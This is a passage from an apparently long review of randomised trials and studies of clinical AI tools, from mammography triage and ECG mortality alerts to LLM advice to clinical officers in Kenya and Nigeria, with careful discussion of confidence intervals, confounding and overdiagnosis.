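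Other evidence also suggests that explanations don't reliably help people judge advice. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier research that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. But *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) reports that some people who had misread a radiology report corrected themselves after seeing the explanation for a wrong AI prediction, apparently because it made them think again.

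On this evidence, requiring an explanation with every output would probably make clinicians follow a system more often but do little to protect them from its mistakes. A hospital that wants clinicians to follow an accurate system more often could instead tell them the system's error rates.

### Debugging and talking with patients

Explanations may be more useful to the people who build and monitor a system. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi has argued that explanations should be used to audit systems for flaws and biases. A clinician in Jabbour's experiment saw only a few heat maps from the biased models, but a developer who looked through a thousand could notice that the highlighted areas often lay over bone in elderly patients, and then test whether the model was misjudging that group. Even an unreliable explanation can suggest such a test, and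 the developer would use the test result rather than the explanation to decide whether to change the model.

Another tool, suggested by Babic and colleagues, lets users change the inputs and see how the output changes. A doctor who wonders whether a risk score already reflects her patient's fever could enter a normal temperature and run the algorithm again. If the score falls, she knows not to count the fever a second time. She doesn't need to know how the algorithm works to do this, though it is harder to do with a scan.

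A heat map can show a patient which part of the lung the doctor is worried about, but a doctor who presents it as the reason for the diagnosis may be giving a false account. Patients may also bring explanations of their own. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes people who arrive already convinced by an AI's fluent but wrong answer, so the doctor has to talk them out of it as well as make the diagnosis.

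The citizens' juries on kidney transplants mostly preferred accuracy to explanation, but they had to choose between the two, so the jurors may still have valued an explanation. Where a readable model is as accurate as a black-box one, a hospital can offer patients both accuracy and an explanation.

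## What happened to patients when algorithms read images and tests or raised alerts

Most of the experiments on reliance and explanations ended when the clinician gave an answer. Whether patients benefit depends on what happens next and how much of it the algorithm controls. A program that determines how many doctors read a scan affects treatment only indirectly, while one that advises against a drug can keep it from a patient who needs it.

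### Choosing how many radiologists read a mammogram

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial program whose code is not public.

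*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were instructed to display the marks only after looking at the scan without them.

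About 92% of the women in the AI group had their images read by a single radiologist. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in that group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. They recalled 83 more women for further tests in the AI group, with only seven more false alarms.

The algorithm determined who read each scan, but radiologists decided whom to recall. They were supposed to recall every woman in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women the program put in this group. Recalling the rest would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 who were recalled. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists need the final say. The small number of false alarms supports them, but whether radiologists were right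 not to recall those 400 women depends on how many of them later developed cancer.

The score also influenced how radiologists read the scans. They could see it while they worked, as Hernström and colleagues intended. Radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low-scoring scans and more common among high-scoring ones should dismiss doubtful findings more often when the score is low. In Bayesian terms, the score changed their prior probability of cancer. The trial can't separate this effect from the effect of the marks.

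How a clinic uses the output may matter as much as the program. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which AI took over part of the second reader's role or sent suspicious scans to a joint meeting. Detection rose by only 4% to 5%. Those studies used different software, which could also explain the smaller gain.

### Whether fewer cancers slipped through

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI (82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (93 women).

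The researchers wanted to save radiologists' time without missing many more cancers, so they designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. They decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The measured ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI-supported reading passed because 18% is below the 20% limit.

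The trial would have shown that AI reduced interval cancers only if the whole confidence interval had been below 1. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 41% of such trials. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "fewer missed cancer cases" and reported 27% fewer cancers of aggressive subtypes. The counts are correct, but Gommers and colleagues present the subtype figures only descriptively, and these figures don't establish that AI prevented such cancers.

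The 20% limit is also a value judgement. At the control group's rate of interval cancer, it would permit about one extra case for every 2,800 women. Some health services would accept that risk to save almost half of their radiologists' reading time, while others with plenty of radiologists might not.

### What the extra cancers mean

Cancers found at screening and interval cancers together totalled 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Since the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of tumours. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra tumours found at screening would probably not have been found within two years without AI.

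Later screening would presumably have found many of these tumours, and earlier treatment may help those women. Other tumours might never have caused harm. Doctors call finding such a tumour overdiagnosis, and the woman gets treatment she does not need, like the patients with mild infections in the earlier example.

Overdiagnosis also makes the trial's sensitivity figures (80.5% with AI and 73.8% without) harder to interpret. Gommers and colleagues calculated sensitivity by comparing the cancers found at screening with those that appeared afterwards, so a harmless tumour found at screening counts as a success.

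The types of tumour give mixed evidence. The largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive, which rose from 67 to 100. But radiologists using AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 without it. They did not find more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper from July 2026, argues that the additional cancers suggest real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Dangerous cancers detected early would have these features, but many overdiagnosed cancers would too.

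*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the three MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. Researchers could learn more about overdiagnosis by comparing the total number of cancers in the two groups after several more rounds of screening. If the control group's total caught up, most of the extra cancers found with AI would have been found later anyway. This comparison will be harder if both groups now receive AI-supported screening, which many Swedish regions have begun to introduce.

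In colonoscopy, detection leads to treatment much faster, because the doctor usually removes a growth as soon as she finds it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two older randomised trials in which highlighting possible polyps raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. In the first trial, the gain was mainly in adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed or died of bowel cancer. The Polish study of possible skill loss also makes it uncertain how well these doctors would perform without the system.

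The same review includes a trial of a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its result. In 900 people, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, which gives a positive likelihood ratio of about 9. The trial did not test whether the screening saved anyone's sight.

### A warning from a heart tracing

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested an algorithm that uses ECGs to predict which hospital patients are likely to die. The trial in Taiwan included 15,965 patients and 39 doctors. Doctors received an AI report for each patient in the intervention group, with a warning message if the predicted risk of death was high.

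Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). If the true effect is that large, the system prevents about one death for every 140 patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, found no other randomised trial that reported a mortality benefit as its main outcome.

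The reduction occurred mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs, for whom the hazard ratio was 0.69. A warning could only help patients who triggered one, so this pattern makes a real effect more plausible. High-risk patients in the intervention group also received more intensive care.

It is less clear how the warnings saved lives. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the intervention group and 2.4% of the control group died of heart disease. That is a large relative difference, but only about a tenth of the hospital's patients had high-risk scores, so it amounts to fewer than 20 deaths if the two groups were of similar size. The whole trial had roughly 55 fewer deaths with the alert, so most of the people saved would have to have been at risk of dying from something else. That is possible, because a high score in the control group also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis. Lin and colleagues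 acknowledge that they can't fully explain the fall in mortality.

This kind of warning signals that a patient is in danger but doesn't identify the disease, so the doctor still has to examine the patient, order tests and find something to treat. The trial therefore supports giving an opaque output enough weight to prompt a closer look, which doctors could do even under a rule against treating on the output alone. It provides no direct evidence about starting a specific treatment because an algorithm recommended it.

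There are also reasons to want a second trial. The upper end of the confidence interval is just below 1, and several of the researchers could profit from sales of the algorithm outside Taiwan's military hospitals. The researchers assigned individual patients, not doctors, to the two groups, so a doctor could have patients in both. If the alerts drew doctors' attention or intensive care beds away from patients in the control group, part of the difference between the groups would come from worse care for those patients. If the alerts made doctors more watchful with everyone, the trial would underestimate the benefit.

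*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) reported less encouraging results from a related trial, in which an algorithm checked hospital patients' ECGs for signs that the heart was pumping weakly. Doctors can confirm this with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, but they ordered one for 17.1% of patients with the AI report and 17.3% without it. Mortality was also about the same, at 4.3% and 4.5%, with a hazard ratio of 1.00. The report apparently didn't lead doctors to order more scans, so it is unsurprising that it didn't save lives. The trial doesn't show whether the algorithm was inaccurate or doctors ignored useful information.

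### Sepsis alerts and the speed of the response

Sepsis alerts are meant to get antibiotics to patients sooner. A study of TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five American hospitals. It compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review from August 2026, mortality after statistical adjustment was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1).

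The review notes that clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly or slowly. They may respond faster to patients who would have done better anyway. To see how much this could matter, suppose that 600 of 1,000 patients have typical symptoms of sepsis and 10% of them die, while the other 400 have a confusing mixture of illnesses and 20% of them die. Clinicians confirm the alert quickly for 80% of the typical patients and 40% of the others, but a quick response has no effect.

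The quick group then has 480 typical and 160 confusing patients, of whom 80 (12.5%) die. The slow group has 120 typical and 240 confusing patients, of whom 60 (16.7%) die. A quick response appears to reduce mortality by 4.2 percentage points, more than the TREWS study found, even though it had no effect.

The TREWS researchers adjusted for differences between patients, which would remove this bias if the hospital records captured everything relevant. But clinicians often respond to things the records omit, such as how ill someone looks. The bias could also go the other way if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients, because a simple comparison would then make quick responses look less useful than they are.

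All the patients compared in the study had an alert, so even without any bias, the result would only concern how quickly clinicians should respond to an alert. A hospital considering buying the system also needs to know what the alerts themselves achieve, which requires a comparison with similar patients whose clinicians don't receive them.

*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (2025) describes a trial in England of screening for atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. Hill and colleagues used an algorithm to find high-risk people among 23,745 participants and offered some of them diagnostic tests. Among those who took the tests, 9.41% were diagnosed, nearly twice the 4.93% in the control group. But among everyone in the intervention group whom the algorithm rated as high-risk, including people who were never tested, 5.63% were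 diagnosed, and the difference from the control group could easily be due to chance. The people who took the tests may have been unusual, and too few people may have taken them for the programme to have much overall effect. A study that reported only on people who took the tests would have missed both possible problems.

Randomised trials of sepsis alerts have mostly measured how quickly patients get treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only 3 of 11 studies of sepsis algorithms had examined what happened after hospitals used them. One of the three was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which about 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert and about 60% without it.

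Faster antibiotics can save people who have sepsis, but alerts also affect people who don't. If a hospital's alerts were as unreliable as those from Epic's first model in Michigan, about seven of every eight flagged patients would not have sepsis, and treating all flagged patients faster would mostly mean giving unnecessary antibiotics sooner.

In another study, Boussina and colleagues compared mortality before and after a hospital introduced an alert for emergency nurses. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points. The fall may have had other causes, because hospitals often retrain staff and revise their sepsis procedures when they introduce an alert, and mortality may already have been falling. A hospital could separate the alert's effect from these other causes by introducing it on different wards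 at randomly chosen times.

### Reviews of intensive care and heart medicine

Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo, Ruiz-Cacho and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials, five of AI and five of other computerised decision support, with about 100,000 patients in total. In eight trials, the tools improved at least one aspect of care, such as how early staff noticed a patient getting worse or how closely they followed a treatment protocol. Only two tools reduced mortality, a sepsis prediction model and an early-warning system that used machine learning.

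A count of successful trials is a crude summary because a trial can fail to find lower mortality either because the system doesn't save lives or because the trial included too few patients to detect a modest effect. Munoz and colleagues also found that researchers often didn't fully report which version of an algorithm they used and how clinicians interacted with it. This makes it hard to tell why two trials succeeded and the others didn't.

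Heart medicine has more trials. In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, Ong, Johnson and Leeson (2026) identified 31, with almost 1.7 million patients. AI significantly improved the main outcome in 22 of them (71%), but this was usually a step in care, such as a diagnosis, rather than something the patient would feel. Most trials followed patients for less than a year, and Ong and colleagues judged only seven to have a low risk of bias.

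They pooled the results of 11 trials in several separate analyses:

| Type of AI | Outcome | Pooled result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support using images | Major adverse cardiovascular events | Risk ratio 0.74 (0.58 to 0.96) |
| Mobile health programs | Systolic blood pressure | 3.18 mm Hg lower (0.86 to 5.50 lower) |
| AI-read ECGs | Detection of heart failure | Risk ratio 1.22 (0.70 to 2.14) |

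The first result matters most for patients. If 10 of every 100 patients would otherwise have a major event, such as a heart attack, a risk ratio of 0.74 means that between seven and eight would have one when AI is used. The trials in this group had similar results, but that doesn't rule out a shared bias. In the trials of AI-read ECGs, about 90% of the variation in results reflected real differences between trials rather than chance, so their average is a poor guide to any particular system.

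Ong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for every outcome. They had too few trials to check whether studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The very large number of patients doesn't solve these problems, because enrolling more people in a biased trial makes the estimate more precise without reducing the bias.

### Algorithms that choose a treatment

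Doctors often combine radiotherapy for prostate cancer with drugs that suppress male hormones. According to *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (2023), trials since the 1980s have consistently shown that adding these drugs improves cancer outcomes. Yet most men with localised cancer who have radiotherapy alone never develop distant metastases (tumours elsewhere in the body). The drugs can also cause hot flushes, loss of libido, weaker bones and possibly heart problems, so doctors want to know who needs them.

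Doctors currently decide whom to give the drug mainly by how dangerous the cancer is, but a high risk doesn't guarantee that the drug will help. Suppose one man has a 20% risk of metastasis that the drug would leave unchanged, and another has an 8% risk that it would cut to 3%. Only the second man would benefit from the drug, but doctors who chose by risk alone would treat the first, even if an algorithm had predicted both risks perfectly.

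Spratt and colleagues built a model to predict the benefit of hormone therapy from digitised biopsy slides and clinical data. As *Catalyzing Precision Medicine* reports, they used data from 5,727 men in five trials and tested the finished model on 1,594 men whom an earlier trial had randomly assigned to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. The model predicted a benefit for 543 of them. In these men, hormone therapy reduced the rate of distant metastasis by about two thirds (hazard ratio 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.63). In the other 1,051 men, the reduction was 8% and could have been due to chance (hazard ratio 0.92, 0.59 to 1.43).

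This is much better evidence than an accuracy figure. Because the men were randomly assigned to receive the drug or not, researchers could estimate the drug's effect within each group by comparing treated and untreated men. The model also seems to identify which men benefit more from the drug. Dividing the first hazard ratio by the second gives about 0.37, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.78, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

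The drug may still affect the risk of metastasis for men in the second group. If 10 of every 100 would develop metastases without it, the best estimate is that treatment prevents about one case, with a confidence interval from about four cases prevented to about four added. A man who would accept the side effects only if the drug reduced his risk by at least three percentage points should probably decline it based on the best estimate, but the data don't rule out a reduction that large.

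The model bears on the dispute between Chan and London over whether doctors must be able to explain their recommendations. A doctor can't tell her patient which feature of his biopsy led the model to predict a benefit, but she can give him the kind of reason she would give for prescribing lithium: among men the model classified the same way, those who received the drug had far fewer metastases.

However, the model did not affect who received hormone therapy in the trial, because researchers applied it to stored slides long after the men had been treated. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer*, a review from June 2026, describes a related tool that predicts who benefits from long-term hormone therapy. It warns that men in old trials may differ from today's patients and that laboratories vary in how they prepare and scan tissue. A model that works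 on one laboratory's slides could misclassify men whose slides come from another.

In ASTuTE, an Australian study, doctors and patients receive an AI test result when deciding about short-term hormone therapy. Wegener, Ng and colleagues published the protocol, *A multicentre implementation trial of an Artificial Intelligence-driven biomarker* (2025), and then interim results in August 2026, *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy*. Changes in decisions show how much weight people give the test. To find out whether that weight is justified, researchers would have to assign some men to decide with the test and others without it, then count metastases and side effects over many years.

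Algorithms that dose insulin control treatment more directly. An automated pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose without anyone approving each change, although most users still enter their meals. Randomised trials of these pumps have mostly measured blood glucose, especially the share of the day it stays within a target range. Glucose control matters to patients in its own right because very low glucose can be fatal, but most trials are too short to detect damage to the eyes and kidneys, which takes years to develop.

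The success of these pumps is only weak evidence for black boxes, because many of the pumps use control rules that engineers can write down. Small dosing errors are also unusually easy to correct, because the sensor generally detects them within hours and the pump can then adjust. A man who declines hormone therapy on an algorithm's advice may not find out for ten years that the advice was wrong, and by then his cancer may have spread.

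## Trials of AI advice on diagnosis and treatment plans in working clinics

Each algorithm in the trials above produced one kind of estimate, such as how suspicious a mammogram looked or how likely a patient was to die. A language model can generate feedback on a whole visit, from the questions the clinician asked to the drugs she prescribed. She may then have to decide which of several recommendations to follow for one patient. Researchers in Kenya and Nigeria have studied how this works with patients who came to a clinic because they were ill.

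### The Kenyan trial

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. Penda's record system includes AI Consult, a tool that sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and displays comments with a green, yellow or red signal, where red means a critical concern. The advice appears automatically, and the officer may ignore it.

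Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI decision support tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis. Neither the research assistants nor the family physicians who judged each case knew which officers had the tool.

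Treatment failed slightly more often among patients whose officers had the tool (102 of 4,693, or 2.2%) than among those whose officers did not (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After statistical adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

Both results can be correct because the adjustment allows for differences between clinics and between officers. The researchers randomised officers, not patients, and the two groups ended up with different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a comparison:

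| Failed treatments | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 24 of 800 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 27 of 1,200 (2.25%) | 24 of 1,200 (2%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic. The AI group still has the higher overall failure rate because two thirds of its patients attend clinic A, where treatment fails more often. Something similar probably happened in Kenya, though a few officers with unusually many failures could also have raised the AI group's rate.

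The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it doesn't establish a benefit, because its confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

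Agweyu and colleagues also call the tool safe. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted to hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. But with so few events, the data are compatible with anything from 70% lower odds of death or admission in the AI group to nearly double the odds. The researchers say the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

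### Better notes and unheeded warnings

The expert panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnoses, their treatment plans and the completeness of their notes.

Whether patients received different care is less clear. Officers used antibiotics correctly for 42% of feverish patients with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also diagnosed and treated high blood pressure at similar rates. Since officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, some notes may have improved more than the treatment did. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, compared with the 4 cents it cost to run the language model. This is one sign that care changed, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and the saving could have come from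 cheaper antibiotics rather than fewer prescriptions.

The effect may have been small partly because officers often disregarded the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases.

These figures suggest that officers relied too little on the advice. They followed it fully in 195 cases, so even if the panel objected to all of those decisions, at least 521 unjustified decisions came from officers who followed it partly or not at all. At most 82 of those 521 concerned advice that the panel had not rated as safe. So in at least 439 of the 1,000 cases, officers departed from safe advice without what the panel considered a good reason.

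An officer may have had reasons that the record doesn't show, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. Red alerts also varied in importance, because either a missing temperature reading or a dangerous prescription could trigger one. Still, officers had little bad advice to reject.

### An earlier study at the same clinics

Penda had tested the tool with OpenAI shortly before, and the results looked much better. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool looked for errors in the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

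The two studies measured different things partly because they had different data. Korom and colleagues used what Penda already collected. Fewer than four in ten patients answered its routine follow-up calls, but notes were available for every visit, and errors in them were common enough for a difference to show within weeks. The reported reductions imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool. In the later trial, research assistants reached almost every patient, so Agweyu and colleagues could count failed treatments, which were far rarer than errors in the notes.

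Most of the errors didn't stop patients from recovering. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the patients who answered the call in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. If every failed treatment resulted from a treatment error and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall to 10, so it could easily have missed a benefit of the size the earlier study suggests.

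The earlier study may also have overstated the improvement in care. By its end, notes by clinicians with the tool were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 for clinicians without it. A physician who reads a fuller note will find fewer omissions, even if the patient gets the same treatment. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where better documentation would make the most difference. The physicians rating the visits also agreed only modestly about which ones contained errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, though the physicians' ratings were blinded.

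Patients' own reports can also be a misleading measure of care. In the same follow-up calls, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate drugs had sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because the first group got the medicine they expected. A tool that prevents unnecessary prescriptions could therefore lead some patients to visit another clinic, and a study that counts those visits as failures would underrate the tool.

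Penda also introduced the tool differently in the two studies. During the earlier one, managers coached clinicians and showed each of them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others, for whom the system recorded alerts without displaying them. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it tested the effect of offering the advice without managers pressing clinicians to act on it.

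The first study may even have reduced the difference that the later trial could find. It took place at almost the same clinics and ended four days before the trial began, so many of the officers were presumably in both. Among clinicians who had the tool in the first study, the share of visits in which their first entries set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes. If some of them later joined the trial's control group and kept their new habits, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect on clinicians who have never used it.

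Penda's safety reports include one death in each group of the earlier study. In both cases, AI Consult had produced red alerts that might have led to better care. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the control group and could not see the alerts. The other was an infant with low blood oxygen. The alerts recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the display was still unreliable.

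### Physicians who examined the same patients

Most of the judgements about quality of care in Kenya relied on clinicians' notes, and a reviewer can't tell from a note that the clinician overlooked a symptom. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* by having a physician examine every patient as well.

One study enrolled 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined each patient and drafted a plan, then revised it after reading comments from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined the patient separately and provided the treatment. The physician later rated the worker's two plans without being told which was which. Since nobody received treatment based on either plan, the study measures the quality of the plans and can't show whether patients would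 have recovered faster.

The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients in response to the model's comments, their diagnoses for 41% and the tests they ordered for 33%. After 95% of visits, they said the comments had helped them provide better care.

The physicians saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was only about one percentage point lower after revision. Given the uncertainty in that estimate, a fall of more than about four points is unlikely. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell from 38.3% to 35.8%, while the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. Very harmful plans seemed to become a little rarer, but the evidence for this is weak.

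The comments also had a mixed effect on which laboratory tests workers ordered. After reading them, workers dropped about 30 malaria tests, only one of which would have been positive. This was a useful saving, because malaria was rare at that time of year. But workers also added 15 tests for urinary infection and 27 for anaemia, and only one of each came back positive.

In the one case with a positive malaria test, the worker misunderstood the model's advice to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug.

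Three academic doctors who read the notes afterwards saw more improvement in the revised plans than the physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues gave them the records of 59 patients, chosen because the physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a big difference between the two plans. The academic doctors found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 48% of the revised ones. For the same patients, the physicians found errors in 93% and 90%. With so few patients, the physicians' ratings are compatible with an improvement of up to 13 percentage points, so the two groups may disagree less than they appear to.

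Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with high blood pressure. The model recommended more care for them, which the academic doctors valued more than the physicians did. The academic doctors may have known more about the long-term risks, or the physicians may have realised from meeting the patients that they had come about something else and were unlikely to keep up treatment. The researchers had in fact instructed the model to give high blood pressure low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. Without following patients for years, nobody can say which group judged the plans better.

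The physicians are also an imperfect standard. Blood tests that the researchers arranged found signs of anaemia in 49 patients. The physicians had ordered a test for only four of them, so a plan closer to the physician's would not have helped the other 45. The health workers had also ordered a test for four of the 49 before they saw the model's comments.

### Which recommendations the health workers followed

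The model recommended about 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, check each change against the physician's plan. About 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear.

The workers followed about a third of all recommendations. Their counts make it possible to calculate how often they followed each kind:

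| Subject of the recommendation | Followed when it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 37% | 34% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |

Overall, workers were only 1.1 times as likely to follow a helpful recommendation as an unhelpful one, so they filtered the advice little better than chance. They did better with prescriptions, where the ratio was about 1.5, and with advice to patients, where it was about 3, but they could hardly tell a useful test from a useless one. A clinic could use such figures to decide where workers' judgement adds most.

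If the workers had followed every recommendation, they would have made about two changes per patient that moved their plans closer to the physician's and 1.3 that moved them further away. They followed a third, making 0.7 changes per patient that moved their plans closer and 0.4 that moved them further away. Accepting every recommendation would therefore have produced a larger net movement towards the physician's plan. But this count treats all changes as equally important, and one dangerous prescription could outweigh several useful reminders.

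Poor notes explained only some of the model's mistakes. When the researchers replaced the worker's description of the patient with the physician's, the model gave better recommendations about tests. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

The panel in Kenya judged that 92% of the advice in red alerts was sound, while only 53% of the recommendations in Nigeria brought the plan closer to the physician's. The Kenyan figure covers only the most serious warnings, and a panel can consider advice safe and appropriate even if a doctor who had examined the patient would have chosen differently. A hospital that has only a figure like Kenya's could therefore give the advice too much weight.

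### Certified software and ordinary reference sources

Regulatory approval doesn't guarantee that a tool will improve diagnosis. RheumNow reports on ALLIANCE, a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. The trial used written cases of rheumatic disease and, unlike the African studies, involved no patients. Its preprint has not been peer reviewed.

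*AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil Science, 2026) describes a trial with 82 physicians from seven hospitals. Physicians given the AI tool Prof. Valmed put the correct diagnosis first in 22.2% of cases before using it and 33.3% afterwards. The control group could consult anything except language models, according to the trial's registration on Veeva, and improved from 23.3% to 35.0%.

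Physicians' accuracy rose by 11 percentage points with the software, but the control group gained just as much from ordinary reference sources. This is a reason for caution about experiments such as the one with CORA, in which physicians answered alone and then again with a language model's advice. Some of the physicians who improved with CORA might have improved just as much with a textbook.

Prof. Valmed alone also put the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, according to ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease*. Its three suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 47.6% of cases, so physicians who always recognised the right one could have done considerably better. Physicians may have matched the tool's 33.3% by copying its first answer, or by replacing some of its right answers and correcting an equal number of its wrong ones.

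The software's clear advantage was speed, with physicians taking 94 seconds per case when they used it and 206 seconds when they didn't. Yesil Science warns that this could lead to "rapid, highly confident errors", and the researchers reported overconfidence and excessive reliance on the software. Yet the physicians who used it were about as accurate as the control group. If the result holds with real patients, a busy hospital could reasonably buy the software to save time, but it would have no reason to expect better diagnoses.

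### Advice that doctors stop opening

AI Consult displayed its signals automatically because Penda had learned that clinicians often don't ask for help. Clinicians had to click a button to use an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

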